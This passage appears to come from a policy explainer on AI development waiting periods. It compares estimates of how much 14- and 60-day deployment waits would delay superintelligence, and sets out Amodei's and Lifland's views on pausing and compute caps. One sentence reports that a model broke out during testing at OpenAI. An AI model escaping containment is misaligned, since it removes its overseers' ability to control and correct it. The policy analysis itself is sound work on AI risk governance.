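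*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These results agree with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the same model. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and neither estimate comes close to that.

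In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude could follow once AI starts to improve itself. Six waits would delay progress by at most 84 days. Lifland is more positive, partly because the experiment lets a company practise the method, but wants a longer wait.

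Waiting to use a new model can partly replace a safety buffer. If the team in the worked example could count on 60 days before anyone used a new model for research, it could install its safeguards in that time, and the trigger for that risk would rise from 7.3 to 10.7 hours. Waiting wouldn't help if someone stole the model or if the model broke out during testing, as one did at OpenAI.

Amodei and Lifland disagree more about whether to slow down further. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits of AI are large. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, and expects it to take many years to make superintelligence safe. Lifland would also rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Regulators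 could enforce a compute cap without judging how capable an unfinished model is, but the same amount of compute would produce more progress as training methods improved.
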